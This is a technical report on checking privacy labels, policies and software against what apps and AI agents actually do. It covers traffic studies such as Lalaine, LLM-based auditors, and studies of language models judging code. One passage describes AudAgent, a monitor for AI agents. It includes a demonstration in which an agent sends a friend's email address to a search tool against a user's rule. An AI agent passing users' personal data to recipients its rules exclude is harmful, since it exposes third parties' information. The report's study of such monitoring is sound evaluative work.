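The last row is not a violation because three minutes of use can't show that an app never sends location to advertisers. For the same reason, a longer test could move a disclosure from contrary to inadequate by catching the purpose that the label declares. The label would still omit another purpose that the traffic points to.

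Lalaine found at least one of these problems in 3,423 of the 5,102 apps, or 67%. The most common was data missing from the label, in 3,281 apps. Contrary disclosures appeared in 1,628 apps and inadequate ones in 677, and some apps had more than one problem. The missing-data finding is the strongest of the three because it does not depend on guessing why an app collects the data.

Lalaine could not detect what servers did with the data they received, so it counted all data sent as collected. Apple exempts data that is discarded after answering a request, so Lalaine would wrongly report a violation in those cases. The exemption is unlikely to cover an advertising identifier sent to an advertising company, since the identifier's main use is to recognise the same phone later.

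To measure Lalaine's accuracy, four students explored 100 randomly chosen apps by hand until they thought they had seen every screen. The test worked on 81 of the apps, and the students found 122 wrong or missing combinations of data and purpose. Lalaine flagged 75 combinations, and 67 of those flags were correct, a precision of 89%. The paper reports a recall of 60.6%, but 67 out of 122 is 55%.

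Most of the problems Lalaine missed were in parts of the apps it never reached. Its automated runs produced 61% as much traffic as the students did, and 34 of the missed problems were in apps that required a login code sent by email or phone. The students found problems in 64 of the 81 apps (79%), while Lalaine flagged only 49, so the 67% figure is probably too low for the apps it tested.

### Why 67% is not the rate for the whole store

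The 67% figure describes apps that Xiao and colleagues picked because they looked likely to handle sensitive data or have an inaccurate label. The team sampled from three groups, and the rates of undeclared data in the last column come from the paper's figures for each group.

| Group | Apps in the group | Apps sampled | Sampled apps with undeclared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls sensitive functions, label and policy agree | 159,233 | 3,668 | 64% |
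| Calls sensitive functions, label and policy disagree | 2,029 | 417 | 57% |
| No sensitive functions found, label and policy disagree | 5,319 | 871 | 50% |

By these figures, about 200,000 of the 366,685 apps were in none of the groups, so the team never ran them. These apps showed neither warning sign and presumably have better labels. The rate of undeclared data across the whole collection would be about 29% if all their labels were accurate, and about 64% if their labels were as bad as the first group's. Both numbers are rough, because the samples in the table add up to slightly fewer than 5,102 apps, and elsewhere the paper gives a far higher count of apps whose label and policy disagree, which would leave fewer untested. The collection was also not a random sample of the store, because the team found the apps by searching for the names of Android apps.

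The table also shows a limitation of studies that compare documents. Apps whose label and policy agreed were no less likely to send undeclared data than apps whose label and policy disagreed. Among the apps whose documents agreed, 2,346 sent data that the label left out, and an auditor that read only the two documents would have passed them all.

### Traffic studies of Google's labels

In the main traffic study of Google's labels, *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (2024), Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 Android apps and followed them over time. According to Silva and colleagues' summary, 81% of the apps misrepresented their data practices on the label. This is higher than Lalaine's 67% for Apple's labels, but it does not show that Google's labels are worse, because the studies used different apps and Google defines collection more broadly than Apple does.

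More recent traffic evidence is narrower. Khatun and Bello describe a 2025 study by Alomar and colleagues that used traffic recordings and inspection of third-party code to look for inaccurate disclosures, but only in Android apps for children. The large 2026 studies mainly compare documents, so there is much better information about how often current labels disagree with policies than about how often the labels are false.

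*Helping Code Reviewer Prioritize* (2023) used static analysis to trace personal data through 15 popular Android apps and compared the results with their privacy labels. It found that the messaging app Kik sent location data off the phone and the travel app Omio sent national ID data, and that neither app's label declared this. Because the method follows data to the point where they leave the phone, it can support a claim that a particular label is wrong, but 15 apps are too few to estimate how often this happens.

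Silva and colleagues ran a cruder check on thousands of games, looking at the permissions each game requested and whether its code called functions that can return sensitive data. The games' labels declared only 36.4% of these possible uses, and their policies 66.8%. But Google requires a declaration only if the data leave the phone, which the check did not test. The check also found possible access to location in 98.3% of the games, which suggests that it counted very weak signs of access.

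A label alone provides even less evidence about its accuracy. Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden (2024), in *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?*, read the labels of 70 Android apps and classed 13% of them, including the messaging app Signal, as under-reporting because they declared no data or only one type. A short label may be suspicious for a shopping app, but an app that really collected only one type of data would have the same label.

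### Why labels are wrong

Much of the undeclared data goes to other companies. In the games that Lalaine tested, the share was 97%. Developers usually add advertising and analytics code as a ready-made package, called a software development kit (SDK), from a supplier such as Google or Meta. The package may send data straight to the supplier, so developers may never see some of the data they have to declare.

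Some SDK suppliers publish guides to what developers should declare, but a developer who follows a faulty guide can publish a false label without meaning to. Xiao and colleagues looked at the 30 most popular SDKs in their collection, found guides for 18 and compared those guides with the SDKs' traffic. Fourteen were faulty: nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was too vague to use. The analytics company Flurry, for example, collected precise location from 76 apps, but its guide did not list location among the data to declare. AppsFlyer's guide listed only approximate location, but the SDK's traffic contained precise coordinates.

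Facebook's guide was vague and said that the company "may" receive various kinds of data. Of the 908 apps that used Facebook's SDK, 694 did not declare the data the SDK collected.

Developers describe the same confusion. Khandelwal and colleagues emailed 30,000 Android developers about oddities in their labels and got 307 useful replies. In 165 cases, the label said the app encrypted data in transit but did not collect or share any. More than half of these developers said a third-party service collected data and they hadn't known whether to declare it, and another 36% did not know what was being collected. Of 130 developers who had changed their label from declaring no data to declaring some, 74% did so after realising that third-party code was collecting it. One developer wrote, "We just keep submitting answers in hopes it's what they are looking for". Only about 1% of the developers emailed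 sent a useful reply, and any who had misled users on purpose were unlikely to say so.

Researchers disagree about how to read Google's form. Khatun and Bello found many labels that declared sharing but no collection, and called this logically inconsistent because data can't reach a third party without leaving the phone. Khandelwal and colleagues thought such a label could be correct if an SDK sent the data directly to its supplier without the developer receiving it. An AI auditor would have to choose between these readings, and the choice would change the verdict on thousands of apps.

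In other cases the app's owner has no control over the label. Small businesses often buy their apps from companies that generate them automatically and fill in the store's forms. Lalaine flagged 15 apps made by one such company, Appy Pie, all labeled "Data Not Collected". One, for a beauty clinic, sent precise location and a user identifier to a server that Appy Pie owned.

Some wrong labels are harder to excuse. An app for members of a trade union sent social security numbers to OneSignal, a company that delivers notifications. OneSignal's SDK receives this kind of information only if the developer's code passes it on, so the developer could not blame hidden behaviour in the SDK. The labels of 347 apps gave "app functionality" as the purpose for data that Lalaine classified as being for advertising. Xiao and colleagues suggest that some of these developers meant to deceive users, but that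 others may count most data collection as part of making the app work. An auditor can't tell from network traffic which explanation is right.

Some developers declare too much. Khandelwal and colleagues found more than 4,000 Android apps that listed at least six of Google's seven possible purposes for their data, and Khedkar and colleagues classed 11% of the labels they read as over-reporting. Instagram's label declared every type of data on Google's form. A label that broad gives users very little information, and auditors can hardly ever refute it by recording the app's traffic.

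A label that omits location fails a conformance check if the app collects location, no matter who caused the mistake. The cause does affect the remedy, because correcting Flurry's guide could fix dozens of labels at once, while punishing one developer who relied on it would fix only one.

### What an AI auditor can be tested against

A tester can measure how often an AI auditor is wrong only by using apps for which the right answer is already known. The hundreds of thousands of comparisons between labels and policies don't establish what any app does, so they could test only whether a model reads the documents the same way an earlier classifier did. Labels are also a poor source of right answers, because the audit is meant to check whether they are accurate.

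Lalaine's recorded transmissions are much better evidence. If a recording contains an identifier that the app's label omits, an auditor that passes the app has almost certainly made a false acceptance. To use such a case, the tester needs the version of the app that was recorded and its label from the same day. Most of these apps have probably changed since 2022, so an auditor that examined today's version could correctly disagree with the old verdict.

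The apps that Lalaine passed are not reliable examples of accurate labels, because it missed so many problems. The students found 122 problems in the 81 apps they explored, and only 67 of those are in Lalaine's output. If a tester used that output as the answer key, an auditor that correctly reported all 122 would appear to have a precision of 55%, because the tester would count the other 55 as false positives.

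The students' list is the better answer key, but it covers only 81 apps, and the students could not see what happened on the companies' servers. It also can't prove that an app is free of problems, so it is a weak test of false rejections. To measure those well, testers need apps whose behaviour they know completely. In practice, they must write the apps themselves or get the source code and server records from the developer.

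## AI systems that compare policies with running software

Lalaine checked labels against recorded traffic without a language model. Several newer systems use one, though none relies on it for the whole audit. Usually the model reads the policy and ordinary code gathers the evidence. Either may produce the verdict. Some systems record data as it leaves a device, while others establish only that the software could send it.

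### Websites that promise to honour an opt-out

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people tell a business not to sell or share their personal information. They can do this automatically with Global Privacy Control (GPC), a signal their browser sends to every site they visit, and businesses subject to the law must honour it. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) tested whether sites that promise to honour the signal behave differently when they receive it.

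OpenAI's GPT-4o read 933 policies covering 998 websites and recorded whether each policy claimed to honour GPC, sell data and so on, answering yes, no or "unspecified". Ordinary code opened each homepage in a fresh browser under six settings, one of which sent the GPC signal, and logged the cookies. Cookies are small pieces of text that a site stores in the browser, often to recognise it later. The code then looked up each cookie's purpose in public databases and counted the "targeting" cookies, which are used for advertising and tracking.

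Among businesses subject to the law, 163 policies promised to honour GPC. Of these businesses' sites, 110 set targeting cookies both with and without the signal, and 43 of those (39%) set at least as many when they received it. The 39% excludes sites that stopped setting targeting cookies entirely when they received the signal, which is the best possible response. The 43 sites are 28% of the 151 that made the promise and had cookie data.

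Even the 28% figure doesn't measure how often sites break their promises, because the law restricts selling and sharing data, and a site could leave a cookie in place but stop its advertising partner from using the data. The figures also come from a single crawl in mid-2025, and cookies vary from visit to visit. Dawoud and colleagues call such mismatches signals for manual review, not evidence of violations. These signals are relevant, since the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a California case involving tracking cookies and ignored GPC requests.

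The researchers checked the model's reading by labelling 100 policies by hand, and GPT-4o agreed with them 97% of the time. Because the policies were chosen at random, this check could reveal claims the model missed as well as claims it invented. If the 3% error rate applied to the GPC question, the model would have misread about 17 of the 567 policies from businesses subject to the law. The researchers also compared their labels for 171 common cookies with published descriptions, and 94% matched on whether the cookie was used for targeting. However, the databases could not classify 29% of all the cookies. Neither check tests the final comparison, because that would require knowing which companies actually stopped selling data.

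The results also depend on what counts as a third party. By the usual definition, which is based on the cookie's domain, 4.3% of the 19,119 cookies came from third parties. But a script from Google or Meta can set a cookie under the website's own domain. When Dawoud and colleagues classified each cookie by the company whose script set it, the share rose to 40.4%.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes Cosmic, a system that checks the consent forms on websites. A language model finds the purposes for which a site's policy says it needs consent, and a web-browsing agent looks for the matching forms. Code translates each form into a list of facts, such as whether a box is pre-ticked. Fixed logical rules, which the researchers wrote with privacy-law experts, then determine whether the form meets European requirements. A person can read the rule behind any verdict, which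 is harder when a model gives the verdict directly.

Cosmic reported violations on 94.1% of 3,598 forms. Its true-positive rate, the share of real violations it caught, was 99.1%. With violations this common, that rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that flagged every form would score 100%. The rules also test whether the software's behavior is legal rather than whether it matches the stated policy.

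### Following an email address through AudAgent

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or web search. The monitor runs on the user's computer and reads the messages between the agent, the model's provider and the tools. In one example, a user gives an agent an email address and asks it to send a welcome message through Gmail.

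Before the agent starts, AudAgent has four language models separately read the privacy policy that applies to the agent. Each model lists the types of data in the policy and, for each type, how the company collects it, for what purpose, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. In the paper's tests, AudAgent accepted a type of data only if at least three of the four models had extracted it.

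Zheng and colleagues give a formula for how much confidence the vote adds. If each of *M* models is right with probability *α*, and *m* of them vote for an entry, the probability that the entry is correct is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *α*)/*α*)^(2*m* − *M*)).

With *α* = 0.8 and three votes out of four, this gives 94%. The formula overstates the gain if the models share errors, and it assumes that the entry was as likely to be right as wrong before the vote.

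The vote helps much less with entries that the models overlook. If each model finds a real entry with probability 0.8, at least three of the four will find it only 82% of the time (4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴), hardly better than a single model. In the test on OpenAI's policy, only DeepSeek's model found "Temporary Chat Data", which the policy mentions in its section on retention, so a three-vote rule would discard it. AudAgent could then flag an agent for handling data that its policy covers.

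While the agent runs, a different program, Presidio, looks for sensitive data in the messages. Presidio is a Microsoft tool that combines text patterns with a small language-processing model and runs entirely on the user's machine. It recognises the email address, and AudAgent fills in the other fields from what the agent does. The table compares the result with an entry based on the policy of the agent platform AutoGPT, plus a 30-day limit that the paper adds for illustration.

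| Field | What the policy allows | What AudAgent observes |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Email address | Email address |
| Collection | Directly from the user | Directly from the user |
| Purpose | Relevant to the task | Relevant to the task |
| Recipient | Google Workspace | Gmail |
| Retention | 30 days | 3 seconds |

AudAgent decides whether the agent complied with the policy using an automaton, a program that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. The address moves to the "collected" state because the user supplied it directly, and to the "purpose" state because the agent used it for the task within 30 days. When the agent passes the address to Gmail, which an ontology links to Google, the address moves to the "disclosed" state and AudAgent reports compliance. AudAgent would have reported a violation if the agent had sent the address to an unrelated search company,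 because no rule would have allowed the move to "disclosed". AudAgent also flags sensitive data that has no entry in the policy.

Two of the fields record less than their names suggest. AudAgent counts a use as "relevant" if the data reappear later in the task, so it can't detect whether a company also uses the address for advertising. "Retention" is the time between the first and last appearance of the data in the messages, so the table would show three seconds even if a company kept the address for ten years.

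Zheng and colleagues prove that when AudAgent accepts a data flow, the flow complies with the policy as the models parsed it. The proof assumes that Presidio detects all sensitive data, but it misses some. On 100 prompts that the researchers labelled by hand, AudAgent's detection had 86% precision and 75% recall. On 100 samples from an already labelled dataset, precision was 64% and recall was 52%. If Presidio misses an email address that the agent then misuses, the automaton never starts and the user sees no warning, which is a false acceptance.

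No test measured how often the final verdicts were right. In one demonstration, AudAgent caught an agent sending a friend's email address to a search tool. This broke a rule the user had added, but Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to collect and process the friend's details. In another, AudAgent blocked agents from handling social security numbers under its own rule, because none of the four providers' policies explicitly protected those numbers. The demonstrations show that the monitor can stop unwanted transfers, but neither caught an agent breaking its provider's published policy.

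Testers could measure the error rates by planting known data in tasks and recording where the agent sends it. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) could be a starting point, since it turns privacy scenarios into tasks that agents carry out on self-hosted services, without exposing real users' data. Its auditor looks for inappropriate flows of information, so testers would also need to add a policy for each task to check whether the agent's behavior conforms to it.

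### Permissions and lines of code

*PrivacyAssist* (Nguyen, Di Tullio and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning system for Android phones that leaves more of the judgment to the language model. When someone installs an app, a small program on the phone lists the permissions the app has received, such as access to the camera or contacts. A server fetches the app's Google Play privacy label and a description of its features. Meta's Llama 3 8B then compares the permissions with the label, using Google's definitions of both, and the phone displays a short warning about any mismatch.

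Two hundred volunteers each chose 15 apps, which left 2,347 after the researchers removed duplicates. Permissions and labels matched fully for only 376 of them, or 16%. The system counts two kinds of mismatch, but neither shows that a label is false.

In the first kind, an app has permission to read data that its label doesn't declare, which is allowed if the data stay on the phone. For example, if Drizzle used the phone's location only to choose which of its downloaded forecasts to display, its label could truthfully leave location out, but PrivacyAssist would still warn the user.

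In the second kind of mismatch, the label declares data for which the app has no permission. This is normal for data the user types in, because an app needs no Android permission to store, for example, a card number entered in a form. PrivacyAssist still flagged Facebook for declaring financial information and messages without a matching permission. 563 apps had only this kind of mismatch, and counting them as consistent would raise the share of consistent apps from 16% to 40%.

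Four master's students checked 100 of the apps by hand, 25 each. The system was accurate for 90 apps and reported some false problems for the other 10. The students found no problem that it had missed. They could have found misses because they reviewed whole apps and not just the warnings, although no second person checked their work. Without the retrieved definitions, false positives rose to about 35%. The students were looking for the same mismatches between permissions and labels as the system, so the 90% measures how well the model makes that comparison, not how often the labels are wrong.

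False warnings could be costly for developers, since 73% of the volunteers said they would cancel an installation after receiving one.

*GDPR-Bench-Android* is further removed from running software. Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025) collected 1,951 examples of code from 15 open-source projects that their annotators judged to violate the GDPR, then asked language models and other tools which articles the code broke. The test includes no privacy policies, so it measures one part of an auditor's skill, connecting code with a written rule, but not the ability to check whether software follows its own policy.

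The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked a correct article first 61.6% of the time when given only the lines of code in question. The best system given a whole file did so 17.4% of the time, even though it could search the code and look up the law. A program that always answered "Article 6", which requires a legal basis for using personal data, would be right for 22.7% of the examples, though the comparison is rough because the file test groups examples together. When systems were asked to list every article that a piece of code broke, none had an average F1 score above 5.75%.

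Some of the fault may lie with the answer key. For example, the annotators gave a single line that opens the phone's camera two labels that a competent lawyer could reject. They marked it as a violation of Article 6 because the code did not check for a legal basis, but an app can ask for consent in another file. They also marked it as a violation of Article 32, which is about security, because the code did not document its use of the camera.

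The annotators worked independently of the models, and a second expert reviewed each example without seeing the first verdict. This makes the answer key more useful than a review of the models' own answers. But every example is a supposed violation, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model wrongly flags compliant code. More than half the examples also come from one program, AhMyth, a tool for secretly controlling other people's phones. Ran and colleagues included such programs because their violations are clear, but these programs look very different from an ordinary weather app.

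### Which systems see data leave the device?

An app's permissions show what data it may read, and its code shows what data it might read when it runs. Only a record of outgoing data shows that the app transferred any. The table compares the four main systems by the kind of evidence they use and by how their developers tested the final results.

| System | Evidence it uses | Sees data leave the device? | Test of the final results |
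|---|---|---|---|
| PrivAudit | Cookies stored in a browser | No, but it sees identifiers that sites can use for tracking | None |
| AudAgent | Messages to model providers and tools | Yes | Demonstrations only |
| PrivacyAssist | Permissions and privacy labels | No | 100 apps, each checked by one student |
| GDPR-Bench-Android | Source code | No | 1,951 labelled violations and no compliant code |

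AudAgent has the strongest evidence but one of the weakest tests, because its demonstrations are cases that it flagged. Reviewing flagged cases can reveal false alarms but not missed violations. If a tool raises 50 flags and reviewers confirm 45, its precision is 90%, but it may have caught all the violations or only a tenth of them. To measure how many it missed, someone has to search the unflagged cases too, or plant violations and count how many the tool finds.

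Nguyen and colleagues' earlier system analysed network traffic, but users first had to remove the phone's built-in restrictions. The researchers expected most people to refuse because this can affect the warranty, so PrivacyAssist reads permissions instead.

*AUTOVR* (2025) describes a tool that automatically explores virtual-reality apps and records the data they send. The tool triggered outgoing data in 44 apps that had privacy policies. PoliCheck, the older comparison tool, then found 170 data flows that the policies omitted and 22 that they disclosed only vaguely. Of the omitted flows, eight contained data on the user's movements in virtual reality and 50 contained hardware information. Despite the much smaller sample, these results are better evidence of what apps do than PrivacyAssist's count of 1,971 mismatched apps.

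The language models tested in these four systems are all more than a year old, and newer ones would probably read policies and match terms more accurately. But a better model still could not determine whether an app with permission to use the camera ever sent a picture anywhere.

### Screens, accounts, regions and consent choices

Coverage is the share of the software's possible behaviour that a test exercises. Suppose Drizzle sends a user's location to an advertiser only if the user is in the United States, has created an account, has turned on storm alerts and has accepted personalised advertising. A tester in Germany who opens the app, declines personalised advertising and looks at the forecast will not observe the transfer.

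With three kinds of account (none, free and paid), four regions and three responses to a consent request (accept, reject and ignore), a tester needs 36 set-ups to cover every combination, even before choosing which screens to open. PrivAudit's crawler had no accounts, did not scroll, and visited from California only. California is the right place to test a promise about the state's opt-out signal, but the results may not hold elsewhere. The crawler both accepted and rejected cookies where it found a banner, but only 27% of the sites had one.

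Dawoud and colleagues also visited up to five inner pages on each site to see what their homepage visits had missed. The homepages captured roughly 87% to 90% of the third-party targeting trackers on a typical inner page. This supports their use of homepages to study ordinary browsing, but the visits did not cover what happens after a customer logs in or pays.

Automatic testers for phone apps have a similar problem. *GraphDroid* (2026) describes how conventional tools may happen to press a "like" button but rarely complete the series of steps that a complex function needs. In Drizzle, creating an account and setting up an alert would be such a series. Language models can help. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes testing methods in which a model interprets the goal of a test and guides exploration towards it.

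Visiting more screens does not always uncover more data flows. In experiments for *Okara* (2026), a system that looks for insecure connections in Android apps, giving the model screenshots as well as a text description of each screen helped it reach more of the interface. But it could slightly reduce the number of new encrypted connections the test triggered. A tester looking for leaks should measure new recipients and new kinds of data as well as screens visited.

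AudAgent partly avoids the coverage problem because it monitors the user's real sessions, which already use that user's account, region and settings. If it detected data reliably, it could show a user whether the agent had broken its policy that day. It could not show whether the agent had broken its policy for other users, or predict what the agent would do with a different request tomorrow.

### What happens on the company's servers

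An auditor that observed everything an app does on a phone would still be unable to check much of what privacy policies promise. Two companies could both run Drizzle, receive a user's coordinates and return a forecast, but one could then delete the coordinates while the other sells them to a data broker. The app's code and traffic would be identical in both cases, so an auditor that observes only the phone must give both companies the same verdict, however capable its model is.

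The only way to avoid being wrong about one of them is to decline to decide. The same limit applies to promises about deletion, employee access and how a company uses data, and to nearly everything in a no-logs claim. AudAgent's design assumes that model providers and tools follow the agreed protocols, so it checks whether an agent sends data to the wrong place, but not whether a recipient misuses data it was allowed to receive.

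Companies can also route tracking through their own domains or servers. PrivAudit identifies the owner of a tracking script by the address from which the browser loaded it, so if a website serves an advertising company's script from its own domain, PrivAudit counts the script's cookies as the website's own. The website could also collect the data itself and send them to the advertising company from its server, so the browser would never contact that company.

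An outsider can sometimes detect a server-side transfer from its effects. A tester could give Drizzle an email address used nowhere else and wait to see who writes to it. A message from an unrelated shop would be good evidence that the address had leaked, but it wouldn't show whether Drizzle sold it or a thief stole it. If no message arrives, the company may have kept its promise, or a buyer may not have used the address yet.

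## Judging source code and compiled programs against a specification

An auditor that read an app's code correctly could answer questions that no recording of its traffic can settle, because the code also determines what happens in sessions nobody ran. Several studies have measured how well language models do this kind of reading, usually by giving a model a short written requirement and a program and asking whether the program meets the requirement. The testers know the answer in advance, so these studies give the clearest error rates available for the judgement step of an audit. However, their requirements cover tasks such as arithmetic and text handling, not the handling of personal data.

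### Short functions with known answers

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models judge programs by reading them, without running them. The programs came from 737 exercises in three public test sets, such as writing a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Each exercise had one correct program and one buggy one, for a total of 1,474 programs. The models ranged in age from OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

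Each model judged each program under three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the results for the first and third prompts on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming exercises.

| Model | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, with explanation and fix | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix |
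|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 0% | 26.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 5.5% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 48.8% |

All five models rejected correct programs far more often than they accepted buggy ones, and the longest prompt widened the gap. Asking for an explanation but no fix raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval from 26.2% to 58.5% but lowered Mistral's from 35.9% to 31.1%. When the prompt asked for both, every model had a higher false rejection rate on every test set than with the yes-or-no prompt.

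Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2%, the reason was a supposed error in the program's logic, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. In 14.1%, it was a requirement that the exercise did not contain. Another 13.2% alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and 11.7% misread the exercise. Complaints about speed or style were rare.

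Invented requirements would be a serious problem in a policy audit. If Drizzle promises to encrypt users' locations in transit, a model might reject the app for storing them unencrypted on the phone, even though the promise does not cover storage.

Even a correct rejection can come with a wrong explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rightly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, it described the symptom correctly 97.5% of the time but identified the type of bug only 65% of the time. GPT-4o graded these explanations, so the figures are approximate. A developer given the wrong type of bug might look for the cause in the wrong place.

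### Why asking for an explanation changes the verdict

Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't improve it. The request for an explanation can still affect the verdict, because the model reads the whole prompt before it answers. Jin and Chen suggest that asking for a fix leads the model to assume something needs fixing. Their results fit this interpretation but don't show what happens inside the model.

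*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether the order of verdict and reason affects accuracy. Twelve models judged 114 pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs, one design at a time. The designs were written in Verilog, a hardware description language. By default, the models gave a verdict and then a reason. When Mahmud asked for the reason first and told the models to trace the circuit's logic step by step, accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points for three models that normally gave short answers.

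Mahmud then tested the two changes separately on those three models. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic while still giving the verdict first tripled the length of their answers and lowered accuracy by about a point. In one case, Google's Gemma 4 declared a circuit correct and then accurately explained why it was wrong. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little. The model should write the verdict last, even if the audit report opens with it for readers' convenience.

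Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer did not help. Mahmud took five answers from each of three models on each design. A model's five answers all agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs, so the majority vote mostly repeated the original mistakes.

An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested prompts that left out the request for a fix. One told the model to describe the requirement, describe what the code did, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o recognised 85.4% of HumanEval's correct programs as correct, up from 52.4% with the yes-or-no prompt. But the test contained no buggy programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%.

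### When the answer key is wrong

In November 2026, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the March experiment with six current models, mostly lighter ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Under the original scoring, these models wrongly rejected 14.9% of correct programs when asked for only a verdict and 20.3% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag's averages for the original five models are 41.9% and 60.7%, respectively.

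Many of the remaining errors were in the datasets' labels. Of the 164 HumanEval programs labeled correct, 17 failed a stronger set of tests. In the largest test set, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), the released code defined its tests but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. Only 91 of the 533 MBPP programs labeled correct were distinct, so one wrong label could count against a model several times.

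Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed these checks and added Java versions of the HumanEval programs. The false rejection rates were then 10.6% when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 16.0% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag examined all 135 programs that were labeled correct but that at least one model had rejected under the longer prompt. Of these, 38 were already known to be defective, and Farrag found defects in another 39. For 29 of those 39, at least one model that rejected the program had named the actual defect.

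With the labels corrected, the false rejection rate was 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for a verdict with an explanation and a fix. The false acceptance rates were 1.0% and 0.8%, respectively. Some of the corrections are debatable because many of the defects appear only with extremely large or small numbers. If those programs count as correct, the false rejection rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7%.

The corrected figures probably overstate the models' performance somewhat. Farrag checked most closely the programs that a model had rejected, so a defective program that every model approved could still count as a correct acceptance. Even so, the 60.7% average from the March study is a poor estimate of how late-2026 models perform. Newer models account for much of the improvement, and corrected labels account for much of the rest.

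Lalaine's output would cause the same problem as an answer key for privacy labels.

### How many accusations are right

The reliability of an accusation depends on how common violations are as well as on the auditor's error rates. If a share *v* of programs violate a claim, the auditor's false acceptance rate is *a* and its false rejection rate is *r*, then the share of its accusations that are right is

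*v*(1 − *a*) / (*v*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *v*)*r*).

Claude Sonnet 4.5's original verdict-only rates on HumanEval were 2.44% false acceptance and 26.2% false rejection. If those rates held for 1,000 programs, 5% of which violated the claim, the model would catch about 49 of the 50 violators but also flag about 249 of the 950 programs that comply, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. If 67% violated the claim, the share of sampled apps in which Lalaine found a faulty label, the model would catch about 654 violators and wrongly flag about 86 programs, so 88% of its flags would be correct.

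| Error rates used | Accusations that are right if 5% violate | Accusations that are right if 67% violate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original labels | 16% | 88% |
| Farrag's six models, corrected labels, verdict only | 58% | 98% |

Approvals, by contrast, become more reliable as violations become rarer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates, about one approval in 600 is wrong if 5% of programs violate the claim, compared with one in 16 if 67% do.

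These percentages are not forecasts for real apps, because the error rates come from short exercises, some with wrong labels, and nobody has shown that they carry over to privacy claims. The arithmetic still applies, so the same auditor could be useful for checking apps that users have already complained about but produce mostly false accusations when it scans a whole store.

One remedy is to test each accusation before reporting it. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the same inputs. They overturned the rejection if the two versions behaved identically, or if the fix failed where the original worked. This cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptance rose slightly for most models. A privacy auditor could similarly run the app and try to record the data transfer the model flagged in the code.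 Recording the transfer would confirm the accusation, while failing to record it would be weaker evidence against it.

### Longer code and planted bugs

Mahmud's circuits are closer to real engineering work than HumanEval's exercises, and the models again tended to err by rejecting correct designs. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but false rejection rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The models again invented requirements, this time about timing and coding conventions. With a spread this wide, one model's error rate is a poor predictor of another's.

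Mahmud also compared two kinds of bug in the same 42 designs. Together, the 12 reviewing models missed 28 of 504 bugs that other language models had made while writing code, but only 9 of 504 that researchers had created by changing a single operation in a correct design. Testing an AI auditor by planting violations in an app may therefore overstate how well it works, since a single inserted line that sends location to an advertiser may be much easier to spot than a leak that developed over years of ordinary changes.

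Evidence on whole repositories, the collections of files that make up real applications, is much more limited. Agentic Witnessing, a design for auditing private code that this report covers later, has been tested on some. In an app like Drizzle, one file might read the phone's location, a second might store it under a vague name, and a third might pass it to an advertising company's package whose source code the auditor doesn't have. To judge the app, a model would have to find and connect all three, whereas the HumanEval and Verilog tests supplied everything it needed.

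### Words around the code

A model's verdict can also depend on text that has no bearing on what the code does. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or had a security flaw. They kept the code the same and changed the sentences around it:

- the author, for instance a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer
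- the task, for instance to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to look for violations of them
- the result of an earlier security check, which the code had either passed or failed.

The wording of the task had the largest effect, and it shifted every model's results in the same direction. When asked to look for violations instead of verifying compliance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 17 percentage points more of the flawed C and C++ code, but also 23 points more of the safe code. The code author's identity hardly affected Claude's overall results but strongly affected several open models. Llama 3.3's detection rate differed by 46 points between a first-time contributor with a record of inefficient code and an experienced contributor praised for fast code. Neither description mentioned security.

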